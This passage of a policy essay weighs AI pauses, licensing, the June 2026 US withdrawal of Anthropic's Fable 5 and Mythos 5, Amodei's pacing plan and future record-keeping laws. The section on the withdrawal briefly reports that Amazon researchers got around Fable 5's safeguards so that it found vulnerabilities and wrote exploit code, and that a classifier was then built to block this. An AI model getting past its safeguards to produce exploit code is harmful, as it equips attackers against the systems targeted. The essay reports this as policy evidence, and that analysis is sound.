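The letter called on developers to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Some of this work happened without a pause, since the White House commitments came four months after the letter and Anthropic's first scaling policy came after six. A pause might have produced rules that applied to everyone, at a time when no company had a better model waiting for release. But researchers could study GPT-4 with or without a pause, and they could not yet study models that act on their own for hours, like those behind the incidents of 2026. A pause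 would also have required a way to define "more powerful than GPT-4", because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training methods secret. It would probably have slowed AI a little, but there is little evidence that it would have made AI safer.

### Federal licences from 2023

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency could license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework in September, but Congress never voted on one. President Biden's order that October required companies to report on very large training runs, but not to get permission for them.

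"Licensing" could mean permission to release a model or permission to train it, and the two have very different effects on speed. Suppose a company trains a new generation every year and each review takes three months. If the review concerns release, engineers can work on the next generation while officials examine the last one. Every model reaches the public three months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If training cannot start until officials approve it, and the company cannot prepare its application earlier, every generation adds another three months, so the third would be nine months late.

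The history of reasoning models suggests how much displacement to expect. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. If an American licence had held o1 back for a year, R1 would have limited the delay in the arrival of reasoning models to about four months, provided that DeepSeek kept to its timetable. DeepSeek might have taken longer without o1 to show that the approach worked. But it had published the main training method behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Together, these facts suggest a delay of somewhat more than four months, but well short of twelve.

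Companies would also have sued and lobbied. Requiring a licence to publish software raises free-speech questions, and a lawsuit could have suspended the scheme for much of 2024. From January 2025, a president who had promised fewer AI rules would have controlled the licences. Officials could have approved every application or used the licensing power against companies they disliked. Claims about what would have happened are therefore defensible only up to about the end of 2025, and those about the second half of that period depend on guesses about one administration.

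Licensing would probably have delayed the public release of the best American models by a few months. Its effect on safety is much harder to judge, because nobody specified what officials would test or what they would refuse to license.

### The withdrawals of June 2026

The United States came closer to licensing AI in 2026. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In the spring, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested vetting AI models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI models over fears that it would slow American companies. A weaker order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on 2 June. It asked officials to design a voluntary scheme giving the government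 access to the most capable models up to 30 days before developers shared them with other partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from both models, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, as it explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026). The table lists the effects separately.

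| | Release | Training | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days; some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after 14 | No limit on training, but Anthropic's foreign staff lost Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for nearly three | Anthropic built a new safeguard; defenders abroad lost access |
| GPT-5.6 | General release came 13 days after the limited one, on 9 July | No limit | OpenAI continued testing with its partners |

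The government delayed access to these models by two or three weeks, but the record contains no evidence that it delayed the next ones. The government may have slowed some research, since the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the people who built the Mythos models included foreign nationals. Commerce's letter of 26 June, which Tech Policy Press describes, let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.

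The episode also shows how close the leading American companies are. If Fable 5 had never returned, GPT-5.6 would have reached the public 27 days after Fable 5 disappeared. It is less certain that GPT-5.6 would have filled the gap completely, because OpenAI compared the model's cybersecurity skills with those of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model.

Whether the withdrawal made anyone safer depends on how serious the flaw in Fable 5 was, and the two sides disagree about that. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Lawfare, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities,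 and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not stop an attacker from repeating the demonstration with another model. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers could check it by running the same prompts.

The government's intervention led Anthropic to train a safeguard within three weeks. This was a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and it blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Anthropic would probably have fixed the flaw without an export ban, since it had doubled the number of people working on such safeguards in the month before the launch. The ban may only have made the fix faster.

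### Does the extra time make AI safer?

A binding rule can constrain developers when a voluntary promise would not. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, argued that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and "rarely work out well for the public". If a rule covers every leading developer, none of them falls behind the others by testing for longer. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries also gain little by giving up such rules, because leads do not last, and cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

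That is a good argument against sacrificing safety for a lead, but it also counts against strict rules in one country. The smaller the gap, the sooner a rival outside the rule replaces the company it holds back. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American limits could hand Chinese companies a victory. A technology industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to American AI. The ban lasted 19 days, which was too short to test either prediction.

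Displacement also depends on which ability is restricted. An attacker could have found the simple vulnerabilities in Amazon's report with many other models. Anthropic says that no other model matches Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting difficult ones. As long as that is true, restricting Mythos 5 postpones the danger. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for the newest abilities and weakens as rivals acquire them.

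A rule can also make people less safe. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June ban cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the ban arbitrary because it followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. A company can't do extra safety work to meet a standard that nobody has announced. Strict limits on release may also encourage companies to keep their best models for internal use, where fewer outsiders can find faults.

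The largest danger is that customers move to a less careful company. Return to the leader delayed by 12 months and the rival 4 months behind, and suppose that everyone uses the leader's model whenever they can get it. Without the rule, that model carries a 0.1% risk of a serious accident each month, or about 2.4% over two years. With the rule, there is no new model for 4 months, people use the rival's for 8 months, and then they use the leader's for 12 months at a monthly risk of 0.05%, because the extra time made it safer. The total is:

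(8 × rival's monthly risk) + (12 × 0.05%)

The total is 2.2% if the rival's monthly risk is 0.2%, so the rule helps, but it rises to 3.0% if the monthly risk is 0.3%, and then the rule does harm. The two histories are equally dangerous when the rival is 2.25 times as risky as the leader was. If the rule had delayed the leader by only 4 months, nobody would have needed the rival's model, and the risk would have fallen even without safer technology.

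These examples favour rules that add weeks of testing at every leading developer over rules that impose a long delay on one. When the delays are short and shared, development has little reason to shift elsewhere, and the rules cover the companies where the most dangerous abilities appear first. The rules help only if companies use the added weeks to find and fix faults, so the content of the testing matters as much as its length.

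### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

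Amodei's November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", sets out a plan that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period in Amodei's rule would slow AI more than a wait of the same length before release. Suppose developers produce a much stronger model every six months and always need the newest one to build the next. A 75-day wait before developers can use each new model stretches the cycle from 6 months to about 8.5, so progress runs at about 70% of its former speed. After four cycles, the delay is 10 months. A 75-day wait before release would delay the fourth model by only 2.5 months, because development would continue during the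 wait. The estimate for Amodei's rule is too high if older models can do most of the development work in the meantime. Some development would also shift abroad, reducing the slowdown, unless foreign developers accepted the same rule.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are meant to control, often by keeping out competitors. The worry is reasonable because compliance has fixed costs. A $10 million safety programme takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% at one that earns $100 million.

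The leading companies' support for regulation is weak evidence of capture, because we would expect it both if they wanted protection from competitors and if they were frightened of what they were building. Their earlier conduct is mixed evidence. Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although its threshold would have spared small companies. Anthropic cautiously supported it. In June 2026, Anthropic protested against the blocking of its own models, but said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process.

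A bill's details would help us judge whether it reflects regulatory capture. Capture would look likely if the bill exempted existing models, imposed the same costs on small developers as on large ones, or let the largest companies write the tests. It would look less likely if only the largest developers had duties and independent officials chose the tests. Sacks's objection also applies to informal control. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that, under secret rules, a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

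### Records a future law should create

Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Without that statement, we would not know that the government delayed the general release by 13 days. Legislators should ensure that such evidence is recorded. The table lists the records that would help researchers judge a law later.

| Question | Record to require | What current evidence lacks |
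|---|---|---|
| Did the law delay releases? | The planned release date, filed before any review, and the actual date with reasons for the difference | Companies rarely reveal their original plans |
| Did it delay training? | The dates and computing power of every large training run | Developers treat most of this as secret |
| Did it change safety work? | Staff and computing time spent on safety, and every test added, shortened or failed | SB 1047 would have preserved test results, but not the reasons for adding or dropping tests |
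| Did harm fall? | Accidents and near misses under a fixed definition, with the amount of use | The committee's version of SB 53 planned only anonymous yearly totals |
| Did the risk move elsewhere? | Surveys of what customers used while a model was unavailable | Nobody has published such a survey for June 2026 |
| Why did officials act? | The test results and reasons behind each decision, published after a fixed period | The 2026 framework is still secret |

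The last gap already limits research. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework. Without it, researchers do not know the government's standard, so they cannot tell whether a company changed its testing to meet it.

Records should begin at least a year before the law takes effect, so that researchers can see the earlier trend. Researchers also need access to the records. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full safety protocols, but the copies that companies filed would have been exempt from public records requests. A future law could seal such files for five years to protect trade secrets, then open them to approved researchers.

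Legislators could go further and decide some details by lottery. Every model would get a basic review, and a random half would also get a longer one. Careful companies would then be no more likely than careless ones to receive the longer review, which removes the main problem with comparing companies or countries. However, there may be too few models to show whether the longer review works. Suppose serious faults appear after release in 30% of models with the basic review and 15% of those with the longer one. With 20 models in each group, we would expect six faulty models against three, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 100 in each group, we would expect 30 against 15, which would be fairly convincing, but reaching that number would take five years if developers released 40 covered models a year. Researchers could learn sooner from outcomes they can measure thousands of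 times on each model, such as the share of dangerous requests its safeguards block.
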